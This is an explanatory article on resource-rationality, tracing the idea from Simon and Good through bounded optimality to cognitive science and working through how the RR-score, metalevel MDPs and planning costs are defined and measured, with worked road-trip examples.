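# Resource-rationality as a measure of decision quality: expected return minus the cost of computation

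## Why the quality of a decision includes the cost of making it

Resource-rationality is a standard for judging how well a person or a machine makes decisions. A way of deciding is rated higher for better results on average and lower for using more time and computation. Research on planning measures this with the resource-rationality score, which is the average return from the plans minus the average cost of making them. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists had been developing parts of the idea since the 1940s, before it had this name, and psychologists took it up in the 2010s to study human thought.

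### Planning a road trip

Suppose a driver is planning a ten-day road trip, and each morning she can take any of four roads. There are 4 possible routes after one day, 16 after two days, 1,024 after five days and 1,048,576 after ten days. If she spent one minute on each complete route, comparing them all would take 728 days without a break. Adding an eleventh day to the trip would increase that to almost eight years. A planner who thought a thousand times as fast could compare all the ten-day routes in under 18 hours, but would need about two years if the trip were five days longer.

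Chess is the standard example in the literature. A player would have to consider about 10<sup>120</sup> continuations to be certain of finding the best move, according to *Beyond bounded rationality* (Lieder, 2018), a dissertation on how people reason with limited time and brainpower.

A *reward* is a number for how good one step of the trip turns out to be, say 8 points for a night in a harbour town and 1 for a night beside the motorway. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole trip. The driver cannot know what the weather will be, so she has to work with *expected values*, which are averages over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the harbour town is worth 10 points in sunshine and 2 in rain, and the chance of rain is one in four, its expected value is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 points.

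A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the planner picks before acting, in this case the route on paper. A *planning operation*, or computation, is one elementary step of thinking, such as estimating the reward at one future stop. A *planning strategy* is a rule for deciding, from what the planner knows so far, what to think about next and when to stop and act. For example, one traveler might read about the towns along the coast road one at a time and book as soon as she finds a good place to end the trip, while her brother works through the entire guidebook before he looks at a map. Their strategies may well lead to the same plan, but his will have taken far more planning operations.

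Researchers usually describe such problems as *Markov decision processes*, in which the world is always in some *state* (the driver is in a certain town on a certain day) and each state offers certain *actions* (the roads out). Every action brings a reward and leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, as when a closed pass forces a detour. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the driver got there.

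That restriction can save a lot of work. If there are 40 towns on the map and a night in each is worth the same however she reached it, the driver can work backwards from the last day, noting the best continuation from every town. With four roads out of each town and ten days, this takes at most 1,600 comparisons instead of a million routes. But the state has to contain everything that affects later rewards. If a second visit to a town is worth less than the first, the state must also record which towns she has seen, and 40 towns allow about a trillion such records, so the amount of computation can explode again. The method also assumes that she already knows what each town is worth, and finding that out is most of the work of planning a trip.

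### The chosen action, and the thinking behind it

The classical way to judge a decision is by the chosen action alone. On this view, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome. The expectation is based on the agent's own beliefs, so the agent does not need to be omniscient, but the standard makes no allowance for the work of finding the best action. Because choosing takes computation and computation takes time, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian concluded in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that "perfectly rational agents do not exist for non-trivial environments".

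The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found modern expected utility theory, noticed the difficulty himself. In a 1967 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he imagined a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from what the person already knows, so complying fully with the theory would mean calculating it, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage thought that wasteful. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and was inclined to expect a paradox, though he could not demonstrate one.

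The alternative is to judge a decision by the value of the chosen action minus the cost of the thinking that went into it. Suppose one driver, Anna, plans for two hours and her trips bring 80 points on average, while another, Ben, plans for twenty hours and his bring 86. Ben decides better if only the chosen action counts. If each hour of planning costs one point, Anna does better, with 78 points to Ben's 66. If each hour costs a quarter of a point, Ben does better, with 81 points to Anna's 79.5. The two are level when an hour costs a third of a point, because Ben's eighteen extra hours bring six extra points.

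The result of this calculation depends on the cost assigned to making the decision, which can't be worked out from the drivers' routes. The calculation also uses averages, so it grades the planning strategy rather than a single outcome. Anna might choose a dreadful hotel after two sensible hours of planning, and someone who throws a dart at the map might have a wonderful holiday, but neither outcome is much evidence of how well they plan.

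### From satisficing to type II rationality

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon and the British statistician I. J. Good both wrote early on about the cost of making a decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon argued in 1947 that efficiency means getting the largest result from the resources at hand, which need not be the largest result overall. Good observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply, so real agents have an interest in limiting both. At that stage, Simon and Good still treated expected utility as the ideal.

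Simon gave a fuller statement in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Economic theory assumed an "economic man" who knows his options, has his preferences in order and can calculate whatever he needs to. Simon proposed to replace him with an organism of limited knowledge and computing power, and to treat those limits as part of the problem the organism faces. He wrote that some of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". His best-known suggestion is a stopping rule. For example, a person selling a house sets an acceptable price, the *aspiration level*, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon soon named this *satisficing*, and in 1957 he introduced "bounded rationality" as the label for the whole programme.

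Satisficing can take far less computation than searching every possibility. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. He then tried a satisficing search on two positions, looking only for a line that led to a clearly won game, and had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each. This was a rough trial by one person on only two positions, but the difference is so large that the imprecision hardly matters.

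In 1955, Simon considered measuring decisions net of their costs. He noted that if the pay-off and the cost of discovering alternatives were measurable in the same units, one could add them up and speak of an optimal degree of persistence in searching. He set the idea aside because an organism does not in general know these costs. The house seller illustrates the difficulty. Simon derived the best acceptance price for each day, but found that computing it requires virtually complete information about the offers likely to arrive on all later days. Most sellers lack this information, and instead start with a high price and adjust it as offers arrive. By 1976, however, Simon was describing the overall problem as finding the best decision "net of computational costs", in a sentence that Russell and Subramanian quote.

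Economists had meanwhile adopted the net standard with fewer reservations. In 1961 George Stigler analysed how long a buyer should go on comparing prices when each further shop takes time to visit and the likely saving shrinks. His analysis put the cost of deciding into the calculation, and it helped make "optimisation under constraints" a common reading of bounded rationality in economics. But as Lieder and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Resource-rational analysis*, Stigler counted the cost of collecting information and left out the work of deciding what to do with it. Taken literally, his model even adds to that work, since the buyer would have to solve the optimal search problem in her head.

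In 1971, Good distinguished ordinary or "type I" rationality from "type II", which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In his example, again from chess, a program with limited time should examine the positions that most help it to choose a good move, and then move. Resource-rationality still uses essentially this definition. However, the definition came without a method for applying it, and it left open how to account for the computation needed to decide what to think about.

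### Machines that reason about their reasoning

Computer scientists had to face that question in the 1980s because they were building systems with deadlines. Eric Horvitz worked on *flexible* algorithms, which produce an answer early and improve it over time. Such an algorithm lets a system estimate at any moment whether another second of computing is likely to improve the answer enough to justify the delay. Reasoning about one's own reasoning in this way is called *metareasoning*. Russell and Eric Wefald applied it to single computations. In 1989 they published a general method for doing parts of the metareasoning in advance, so that a running program could estimate with little computation how one more computation would affect what it was going to do. The expected gain from a computation minus its cost later became known as the value of computation.

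Lieder summarises ideal rational metareasoning as selecting the computations that maximise the rewards of the resulting decisions minus the costs of the computations. Later researchers modelled this selection, too, as a Markov decision process, in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations, plus an action that ends deliberation.

Metareasoning also takes computation. Choosing the ideal sequence of thoughts can be harder than the original problem, and adding a layer of reasoning to control the cost of metareasoning would require another layer to control that one, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian thought that this problem could not be solved one decision at a time. They proposed optimising the agent's *program* instead, the fixed set of instructions that generates its computations and actions throughout its life. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if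 its program does at least as well in its environment as any other program that its hardware could run.

Horvitz's web page *Bounded optimality* traces the notion to his own 1987 paper, which aimed to optimise a system's expected utility over the full series of challenges it would meet. According to a summary by Furcy (1999), Russell and Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing* proposed redefining artificial intelligence as the design of bounded-optimal agents. Russell and Subramanian later added exact definitions and some proofs. They showed how to construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, and illustrated the result with an automated mail-sorting facility.

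Judging programs instead of decisions changes what counts as a mistake. A perfectly rational chess player is impossible. A "calculatively rational" player, in the 1995 paper's terms, eventually finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. A bounded-optimal player can exist because the definition compares only programs that the machine can run. Such a program may often choose a computation that is not the best available, and it is right to do so if finding the best one would take more computing time than the improvement is worth. Bounded optimality coincides with Good's type II rationality only when the designer is building the agent for a single decision in a single situation.

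### From programs to people

In 2015 the cognitive scientists Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman applied bounded optimality to human thought and called it *resource rationality*, a term Lieder and colleagues had used in 2012. The brain took the place of the hardware, and a cognitive strategy took the place of the program. A person counts as resource-rational if her strategies do as well as any that a human brain could carry out in her environment. To apply this, a researcher has to state which elementary operations the mind can perform and what each costs. As an example of such an assumption, Lieder and Griffiths include counting and recalling something from memory, but not applying Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory for updating beliefs on new evidence.

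Strictly, the definition covers an entire life, which nobody can optimise over. Lieder and Griffiths therefore assume that life divides into separate episodes. The value of using a strategy in one episode is the utility of the resulting decision minus the cost of the time and mental resources it takes, since the person can't use those for later decisions. This assumption lets the definition be applied to a single decision, giving a figure like Anna's 78 points.

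Lieder and Griffiths also reply to the regress. People need not work out the best strategy on the spot, because in most cases evolution, childhood development and learning have already done the search, which often produces a simple rule of thumb. This differs from Stigler's account, in which the buyer has to do a calculation in every shop. The reply is a hypothesis about people, though, and Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

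They give two views on whether resource rationality is a norm for human thinking. They write that bounded optimality provides a realistic norm for cognitive strategies, given reasonable assumptions about human capacities. A few pages later, they describe resource rationality as a methodological device for building models of the mind, not as a new standard for assessing people's judgments. A researcher who grades people's planning by a resource-rationality score is using it as a norm.

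## How the score is defined

Anna scored 78 points in the road-trip example, which is an average return of 80 minus 2 for two hours of planning. The formal definition starts from the entire life of the person doing the thinking and reaches that subtraction through a series of simplifications. Each simplification makes the score easier to calculate but leaves something out.

### From a lifetime to a single decision

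Lieder and Griffiths begin with the best mind that a brain could run. Suppose that a person with brain B lives in environment E. A mind, m, is a rule that takes her life history so far, l<sub>t</sub>, and returns her next action, A<sub>t</sub>. The set M(B) contains every mind that her brain could support. The utility function u puts a value on a complete life, l<sub>T</sub>, where T is the unknown moment at which it ends. The resource-rational mind, m\*, is then

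m\* = argmax<sub>m ∈ M(B)</sub> 𝔼[ u(l<sub>T</sub>) | E, A<sub>t</sub> = m(l<sub>t</sub>) ]

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an expected value, the vertical bar means "given", and argmax means "the m that makes the following quantity largest". Of all the minds her brain could run, m\* is the one whose decisions would give her the best life on average.

This formula has no separate term for the cost of computation. Thinking lowers the score only because the world carries on in the meantime. The formula applies Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality to people. They describe an agent by a function from everything it has perceived to its next action, which can be empty while the agent is still thinking. A driver who studies a map until noon has in effect chosen to do nothing all morning, and her life is worse by whatever the morning was worth.

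If life divides into separate episodes, as Lieder and Griffiths assume, the best strategy for a single decision is

h\* = argmax<sub>h ∈ H(B)</sub> ( 𝔼[ u(result) ] − 𝔼[ cost(t<sub>h</sub>, ρ, λ) ] )

Here h is a strategy, H(B) is the set of strategies the brain can carry out, and the result is the decision, judgment or change of belief the strategy produces. The strategy runs for a time t<sub>h</sub> and uses or blocks an amount ρ of mental resources. λ is what one unit of those resources would have been worth elsewhere, per unit of time. On the simplest reading, the cost is the product of t<sub>h</sub>, ρ and λ. If an hour of full attention is worth 4 points, an hour of planning that takes up half her attention costs 2 points. Both expected values depend on the brain, the environment, the strategy and the starting point, meaning what she has observed and what she already believes.

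The cost term now stands in for the rest of her life, but incompletely, because one decision can affect later ones in ways other than using up time and attention. What the driver learns about the coast while planning this year's trip might save her a day of planning next year, but she gets no credit for that if each trip counts as a separate episode. The formula also assumes that the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, although Lieder and Griffiths give a further version for a planner with limited information about her environment. *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2026), by Lieder, Frederick Callaway and Griffiths, is a book-length account of the framework with a mathematical appendix.

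### A score for every strategy

Both formulas identify only the best mind or the best strategy. To grade someone who uses a different strategy, researchers need the quantity inside the brackets. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, therefore split the definition in two. The *resource-rationality* of using strategy h is

RR(h, E, B) = 𝔼[ u(result) ] − 𝔼[ cost(t<sub>h</sub>, ρ) ]

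with the price of the resources now folded into the cost function. A strategy is *resource-rational* if its average RR over the environment is the highest among the strategies in H(B).

So resource-rationality is a matter of degree, but a strategy counts as resource-rational only if it has the best score in H(B). A strategy that falls short by a hundredth of a point doesn't count, though for most purposes it is as good. A resource-rational strategy can still score badly if all the roads are bad. And because the comparison includes only strategies in H(B), a computer may well score higher than a person's resource-rational strategy by using strategies the person can't carry out.

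An earlier definition, in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015), scored sequences of elementary operations instead of strategies. Under this definition, a sequence is resource-rational if it maximises the expected utility of the result minus the cost of computation. A planner following a sequence carries out the same operations whatever she finds, while a strategy lets her react to what she finds. In the example below, that is enough to beat every fixed sequence.

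### Counting planning operations

The version that researchers calculate in planning experiments comes from Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*:

RR(h, e) = 𝔼[ R<sub>total</sub> | h, e ] − λ · 𝔼[ N | h, e ]

R<sub>total</sub> is the return from carrying out the plan, N is the number of planning operations the planner performs before acting, and e is the environment. The first term is the expected return and the second is the expected cost of planning. Heindrich, Consul and Lieder (2024) call the result the *RR-score* in *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments*.

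λ is now the cost per operation instead of the cost per unit of mental resources per unit of time. It may be a fee that an experimenter charges or an estimate of mental effort. Utility is now a simple sum of rewards, so if a traveller would find one terrible night much worse than two mediocre ones, the rewards themselves have to reflect that. The notation no longer includes the brain, whose abilities are represented only by the list of operations that a strategy may use. The world also doesn't change during planning. In the general definition, a hotel could fill up while the traveller was deciding, which would make the result worse. Here the hotels' availability stays the same, so deliberation costs only λ per operation.

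Assigning the same cost to every operation is a further simplification, and researchers can easily drop it. He and Lieder (2024), in *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, had people plan a route through a maze in which they could pay to reveal the reward at a location. The fee was 1 point next to the start, 3 points in the middle and 30 points at the outer edge. The score was the sum of the rewards on the chosen route minus the sum of the fees paid, which replaced λN.

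In that maze, exactly one branch began with a positive reward, and at its outer end one location held +50 points and another −50. The best strategy is to find that branch using the 1-point looks next to the start, then look at just one of the two outer locations. Guessing between them earns 0 points on average. One look shows which location holds +50 and deducts 30 points, for a net gain of 20. Looking at the other location too would deduct another 30 points and reveal nothing new. A count of operations would not capture most of this, because three looks deduct 3 points next to the start and 90 at the edge.

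### Planning as a sequence of choices

The two expected values in the score depend on what the planner discovers while planning, because each discovery affects what she does next. Researchers therefore calculate them with a Markov decision process whose actions are computations, called a *metalevel* MDP. Hay, Russell and colleagues formally defined metalevel MDPs in *Selecting Computations* (2012), and the planning studies use close variants of their definition.

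A small example shows all the parts. A traveller has to take one of two routes. Each is worth −10, −5, +5 or +10 points, with equal probability and independently of the other. Before leaving she may look up either route, which reveals its exact worth and costs λ points. Her metalevel MDP has four ingredients:

- The states are *belief states*, which record what she currently believes about the rewards. For each route she either knows one of four values or knows nothing, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 belief states, plus an end state.
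- The actions are the planning operations, in this case a look at route A or a look at route B, and the action of stopping, written ⊥.
- The *transition probabilities* describe how an operation changes her beliefs. A look at an unknown route leads to each of four new belief states with probability one quarter.
- The *metalevel reward* is −λ for every operation. For stopping, it is the expected return of the best plan given her beliefs at that moment.

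A look at a route worth −10 costs her λ, not 10 points. She would lose the 10 points only by taking the route.

Modeling other kinds of thinking requires changing only the beliefs and transitions. In Heindrich and colleagues' model, a look gives the planner a noisy estimate of the reward, and she may look again. Her new belief is an average of her old belief and the new estimate, each weighted by its precision. If she expects a reward of 0 and gets an equally precise estimate of 10, her expectation rises to 5. A second estimate of 10, with the same precision as the first, raises it to about 6.7.

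An *episode* runs from the first thought to the moment of stopping. If the traveller performs N operations, she collects −λ a total of N times and then the value of the best plan in her final belief state, b<sub>N</sub>:

total metalevel reward = −λN + (expected return of the best plan given b<sub>N</sub>)

The average of this total over many episodes is the expected return minus λ times the expected number of operations, which is the RR-score. Hay and colleagues prove the general version of this result, so researchers can find the resource-rational strategy with any method that finds the best policy for an MDP, at least while the number of belief states is manageable. With twelve locations of this kind instead of two routes, there would be 244 million belief states.

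The identity holds only if the MDP is *undiscounted*, meaning that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Many MDPs multiply a reward by some factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a plan worth 10 points would count for only 8.1 after two looks, so each look would lower the traveller's score twice, once through λ and again through the discount.

Researchers differ on what to count as the reward for stopping. Heindrich and colleagues use the actual rewards on the chosen path. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use the return that the planner expects, and point out that if her model of the world is unbiased, this has the same average as the actual rewards and varies less. But if she wrongly believes that unexplored routes usually have high rewards, her optimism inflates the expected return, and only the actual rewards give the right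 score.

### The two routes worked out

If the traveller never looks, she takes a route at random. Her expected return is (−10 − 5 + 5 + 10) / 4 = 0, and there is no computation cost to subtract, so her score is 0 whatever λ is.

If she looks at route A and then decides, she takes it when it shows +10 or +5. When it shows −5 or −10, she does better taking route B without looking at it, which is worth 0 on average. Her expected return is (10 + 5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 3.75, and her score is 3.75 − λ.

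This strategy also illustrates the two ways of counting the reward for stopping. The expected returns at the moment of stopping are 10, 5, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The rewards she actually collects have the same average but a standard deviation of 7.0, because route B can yield anything from −10 to +10. A researcher who used the actual rewards would need almost three times as many trips to estimate the return equally well.

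If she always looks at both routes, she takes the better one. Of the 16 equally likely pairs of values, the better route is worth +10 in seven, +5 in five, −5 in three and −10 in one. The expected return is (70 + 25 − 15 − 10) / 16 = 4.375, and the score is 4.375 − 2λ.

Half of those second looks are wasted. If route A shows +10, route B cannot be better, and if route A shows −10, route B cannot be worse, so she already knows which to take. The second look can change her choice only after +5 or −5. After +5, she expects 5 points without a second look and (5 + 5 + 5 + 10) / 4 = 6.25 with one. After −5, she expects 0 without it and (−5 − 5 + 5 + 10) / 4 = 1.25 with it. In either case, the second look is worth 1.25 points before its cost is subtracted.

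An adaptive strategy looks at the second route only in those two cases. Its expected return is (10 + 6.25 + 1.25 + 0) / 4 = 4.375, the same as always looking at both routes, but it takes only 1.5 looks on average, so its score is 4.375 − 1.5λ.

| Strategy | Expected return | Average looks | Score at λ = 0.5 | at λ = 1 | at λ = 2 | at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never look | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
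| One look | 3.75 | 1 | 3.25 | 2.75 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Always two looks | 4.375 | 2 | 3.375 | 2.375 | 0.375 | −3.625 |
| Second look only after +5 or −5 | 4.375 | 1.5 | 3.625 | 2.875 | 1.375 | −1.625 |

At λ = 1 the adaptive strategy scores 2.875, the highest of the four and of all possible strategies. Since the routes are interchangeable, the only choices are whether to look at all and which of the four possible first results should prompt a second look. A second look raises the expected score only after +5 or −5. The best fixed sequence, as Griffiths and colleagues define it, is a single look, which scores 2.75.

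As with Anna and Ben, the ranking depends on λ, the number of points subtracted for each look. When a second look is useful, it adds 1.25 points to the expected return, so the traveller should never take one if λ is above 1.25. A first look with no second look after it adds 3.75 points, so a single look is best when λ is between 1.25 and 3.75, and above that she should set off without looking. Always looking at both routes is best only when λ = 0, where it ties with the adaptive strategy. It beats a single look only when λ is below 0.625.

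A different formula could also change the ranking. Griffiths and colleagues mention expected utility per unit of time as another criterion for the best use of resources. Suppose a look and the journey each take one minute. A single look then earns 3.75 points in two minutes, or 1.875 a minute, and the adaptive strategy earns 4.375 points in two and a half minutes, or 1.75 a minute. The single look is better by this criterion, although the adaptive strategy has the higher RR-score at λ = 1.

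### One trip is a poor guide

The score is defined for a strategy in an environment, and the result of a single trip can be very misleading about it. Suppose that at λ = 1 one traveller always takes route A without looking, while another uses the adaptive strategy and looks at route A first. The first traveller does better in 10 of the 16 equally likely cases. If both routes are worth +5, for example, she gets 5 points and the second traveller gets 3. But the first traveller is ahead by only one or two points in those ten cases and behind by between 3 and 19 in the other six, so the adaptive strategy is 2.875 points better on average. Choosing the strategy that does better on most trips would therefore be a mistake.

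The same strategy can be good in one environment and bad in another. If the routes were worth −1, −0.5, +0.5 or +1, a look that deducts 1 point would raise the expected reward by only 0.375 points, so the traveller should not look at all. The ranking of strategies depends on how large λ is relative to the differences between the rewards. If an experimenter multiplies λ and all the rewards by ten, every score is ten times as large and the ranking is unchanged.

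Adding 10 points to every reward also leaves the ranking unchanged, since every score goes up by 10. But at λ = 1, never looking scores 0% of the best possible score in the original example and 78% (10 out of 12.875) with the extra 10 points, although the traveller behaves in the same way and falls short of the best score by the same number of points. A difference between two scores is therefore safer to interpret than a ratio. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, by Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, reports an experiment with the same four reward values as the original example, a fee of 1 point and routes with three steps.

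### Which operations, as well as how many

Suppose the traveller takes a second look only after +10 or −10. She still looks 1.5 times on average, as with the adaptive strategy, but the second look never improves her choice. Her return stays at 3.75, so at λ = 1 her score is 2.25 instead of 2.875, a difference due entirely to when she takes the second look.

The best option to look at first can depend on another option whose value is already known. Hay and colleagues show this with three options, where each look subtracts 0.2 from the score. The first option is worth −1.5 or +1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, in each case with equal probability. The third has a known value. If that value is 0, it is best to look at the first option, which gives a score of 1.05, against 1.0125 for starting with the second and 1 for deciding at once. If the known value is 1, it is best to start with the second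 option, which gives 1.2, against 1.1375 for starting with the first. The first two options are the same in both cases, but the higher known value provides a better fallback if the second option turns out to be worth only 0.25, so looking at the second option becomes more useful. A planner that gives each option a fixed priority, based on that option alone, therefore can't be sure of looking in the right order.

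The exact value of computation (VOC) of an operation in a given belief state is the expected gain in decision quality from performing it and then planning optimally, compared with stopping at once, minus the cost of that operation and any that follow. At λ = 1, the VOC of a second look is 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 after +5 or −5, and −1 after +10 or −10. Stopping has a VOC of zero by definition. The resource-rational strategy chooses the operation with the highest VOC and stops when none is positive.

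The words "and then planning optimally" matter because an operation that is useless alone can still be useful as the first in a series. In one test problem from Callaway, Gul and colleagues, an agent must predict one of two outcomes, such as whether a share price will rise or fall. It gains 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. It starts with no idea which outcome is more likely, and each step of deliberation gives it one piece of evidence for one of them.

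After one piece of evidence, the agent has a two-in-three chance of being right and expects to gain 1/3 of a point. Gathering only one more piece leaves that average unchanged, because the second piece may agree with the first, which raises the expected gain to 1/2, or contradict it, which lowers the gain to 0. But if the agent plans to gather a third piece whenever the first two disagree, its expected gain rises to 0.4. This plan takes 1.33 more steps on average and adds 0.067 points to the expected gain, so it is worthwhile if the cost of computation is below 0.05 points per step. At such a cost, an agent that considered only the immediate effect of the second piece would stop too soon.

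There is also a limit to how much planning is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues prove that the best strategy's average number of operations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the points deducted per operation. If knowing everything about every town would improve the driver's trip by 20 points on average, and half a point is deducted for each operation, the best strategy uses at most 40 operations on average, however many towns are on the map. If she averaged more than that, she would score higher by leaving at once without planning.

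This limit holds on average, but not on every occasion. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, with equal probability. The planner can simulate the second option as often as she likes. Whenever she has seen as many successes as failures, she knows exactly as much about it as she did at the beginning. If a simulation was worth running then, it is worth running now, because the cost of the earlier simulations is the same whether she continues or not. Long runs of balanced results are very unlikely, but when one occurs, a planner who follows the best possible strategy will incur a computation cost greater than the decision was worth.

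## What the cost of thinking is and how it is priced

The score deducts λ points for each planning operation, and that one number stands for several losses. An hour the driver spends planning her route is an hour she can't spend earning money or sleeping, which is the *opportunity cost* of her time. Planning also occupies her attention and memory, so she can't follow a conversation while she does it. She may find it tiring or dull, and she may have to pay for information, such as a guidebook.

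Only the guidebook comes with a price. The opportunity cost is easy to express in points, at least in principle, because it is the reward the same hour would have brought elsewhere. Felt effort has no such direct conversion, but a researcher can infer one from what a person will give up to avoid the effort. If the driver would accept a trip worth 3 points less to avoid an hour with the map, that hour of effort costs 3 points, though the figure holds only for her and perhaps only for that evening.

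Lieder and Griffiths trace people's mental limits to the anatomy, physiology and metabolism of the brain, but they model the limits more abstractly, for example as processing speed or the capacity for doing several things at once. They hold these limits fixed when deriving the best strategy, but note that a large enough change, for instance through exhaustion, may call for a new analysis. A λ measured when a person is rested may therefore be inaccurate once they are exhausted.

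Adding up the separate costs can also count the same loss twice. This happens if people feel effort because they could be using their attention for something better, and a researcher deducts one amount for effort and another for the lost opportunity.

### A fee for each click

The simplest approach is for the experimenter to set the cost of thinking. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues deducted 1 point for each click that revealed a reward, as did Consul and colleagues. Because rewards and costs were both in points, the researchers could compare them without conversion and calculate the best possible score before the experiment began.

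But a fee doesn't include the time and effort that participants also spend on each click. Suppose that each look in the two-route example takes 1 point in fees and effort worth another half a point. The traveller's real λ is then 1.5, so she should take a single look, which earns her 2.25 points after fees and effort, compared with 2.125 for the adaptive strategy. A researcher who assumes that λ is 1 will score her at 2.75 points out of a possible 2.875 and conclude that she plans slightly too little. Higher stakes reduce this problem. If rewards and fees were ten times as large, the half point of effort would no longer change which strategy is best.

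### A delay for each click

Several of the same researchers later charged no fee and instead made participants wait three seconds after each click. This is closer to ordinary thinking, which takes time but no money. The wait had no set value in points, so the researchers inferred one, λ, from each participant's clicks. They calculated the optimal strategy for each of 81 values of λ between 0 and 4, allowed for random errors, and kept the value that made the participant's clicks most probable.

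Participants' earnings give a rough idea of what λ to expect. They earned about $10.50 an hour on average, and a point was worth half a cent, so three seconds were worth 0.87 cents, or about 1.75 points. Someone with a fitted λ near 1.75 is planning as if time were the only cost. A much higher value could mean that she found the task unpleasant or had something better to do, or that she planned badly and the fitting procedure counted her mistakes as a cost.

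In the two-route example, suppose that a traveller never looks at either route. If the experimenter has fixed λ at 1, the traveller scores 0 and falls 2.875 points short of the best strategy. If a researcher instead fits λ to her behaviour, any value above 3.75 makes never looking the best strategy, so the shortfall disappears even though her planning hasn't changed. The researcher sees zero clicks whether she is very short of time or has misread the instructions and believes that looking is pointless. Behaviour also gives only a range for λ. A single look, for example, fits any value between 1.25 and 3.75.

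A traveller who takes a second look only after seeing +10 or −10 gains nothing from it, so no positive cost per operation, λ, makes her strategy the best one. A single cost per operation can justify planning too little, but not looking in useless places.

A researcher can also test a fitted λ by changing the stakes. If looking costs the traveller 4 points, she is right not to look when the rewards are between −10 and +10. If the rewards become ten times as large, a first look adds 37.5 points to her expected return and a useful second look adds 12.5, so she should follow the adaptive strategy. If she still never looks, a cost of 4 points does not explain her behaviour.

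### A set of costs for each person

Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People’s Subjective Planning Costs*, assigned each person five costs in addition to the fee. An effort cost is the same for every click. A depth cost grows with the number of steps a person looks ahead, and a distance cost grows with how far she has to move the mouse. A fourth cost applies when she looks at a location before looking at the one that leads to it, and a fifth applies when she looks at a location before looking at any that it leads to.

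Each cost has a weight. If someone's effort weight is 2 and her depth weight is 3, looking one step ahead costs her 1 point for the fee, 2 for effort and 3 for depth, or 6 in total. Looking three steps ahead costs her 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 points. Felso tried six values for each weight and four levels of randomness in people's choices, which gave 31,104 combinations, and picked the most probable combination for each person.

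In the first experiment, 122 people planned 40 routes of three steps each. Rewards ranged from −4 to 4 points at the first step, −8 to 8 at the second and −48 to 48 at the third, so it helped to look at the third step first. Felso fitted the models to the last 20 routes, after people had had a chance to learn this. For the group as a whole, the model with all five costs did best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. When Felso allowed the best model to differ between people, simpler models did better. The model with only the distance cost best explained about 19% of people and the one with only the effort cost about 16%, while the full model best explained an expected 0.03 people out of 122.

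The model in which the fee was the only cost did even worse, with an expected 0.01 people. This is evidence against the assumption that participants experience a 1-point fee as a cost of exactly 1 point. Still, 74 of the 122 participants mostly used a strategy close to the optimal one, so the result doesn't mean that they planned badly. With a modest extra cost, the far locations are still the best place to look, and the cost mainly affects when to stop.

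In Felso's model, the depth cost alone can't explain why some people look only at the nearest locations; the other costs or randomness must contribute. A first look at the far end raises the expected return by 18 points, compared with 1.5 points for a look at the first step. The depth weight would have to be above 8.25 to make the near look better than the far one. At that weight, the near look would cost more than 9 points and gain only 1.5, so the person should not look at all.

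People who never look pose the opposite problem, because too many combinations fit them. A depth weight of 7.5 with no effort cost makes every look not worth taking, and so does a depth weight of 2.5 with an effort weight of 10. Felso acknowledges that the inference is *ill-posed*, meaning that different costs can lead to the same behaviour. A person may also plan little because they care less about distant rewards or dislike risk, rather than because of the costs. When Felso added both factors to the model, it fitted better on the same criterion, but its simulated behaviour did not match people's.

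Felso also had 335 people plan with delays that depended on how far ahead they looked. In one condition, they had to wait 7, 12 or 17 seconds after looking one, two or three steps ahead. The delays cut the average number of clicks per route from 3.6 to 1.7. Felso then tried to infer from people's behaviour whether their imposed depth cost was high or low, and was right about 70% of the time. For the effort cost, the figure was 51%, close to chance. Part of the reason may be that the manipulation of effort cost failed, since people with a longer fixed delay did not click noticeably less than those with a shorter one.

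For the second check, 710 people planned routes and then answered questionnaires about things like anxiety, impulsiveness, regret and how much they plan in daily life. Adding the fitted costs to age, gender and an intelligence test did not significantly improve the prediction of any of the 15 measures. The study had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of the size Felso had specified in advance. Questionnaires are imperfect, and nobody had tested whether a person's fitted costs stay the same from week to week. Still, if a high depth cost reflected a general reluctance to think ahead, one would expect some sign of it in how people described their own planning. For now, the fitted costs are better treated as a description of how someone behaved in one task than as a measurement of that person's cost of thinking.

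### The best achievable rate as the price of time

A three-second delay matters only because of what else a person could do in that time. If she could use it for another round of the same task, the task determines the cost of the delay.

Suppose that the traveller in the two-route example starts a new trip as soon as the last one ends, and that looking is free but takes one unit of time. She wants as many points per unit of time as possible. Let R be a strategy's average return per trip, T the average time per trip including the journey, and r\* the highest rate that any strategy achieves. For every strategy, R/T is at most r\*, so

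R − r\*T ≤ 0

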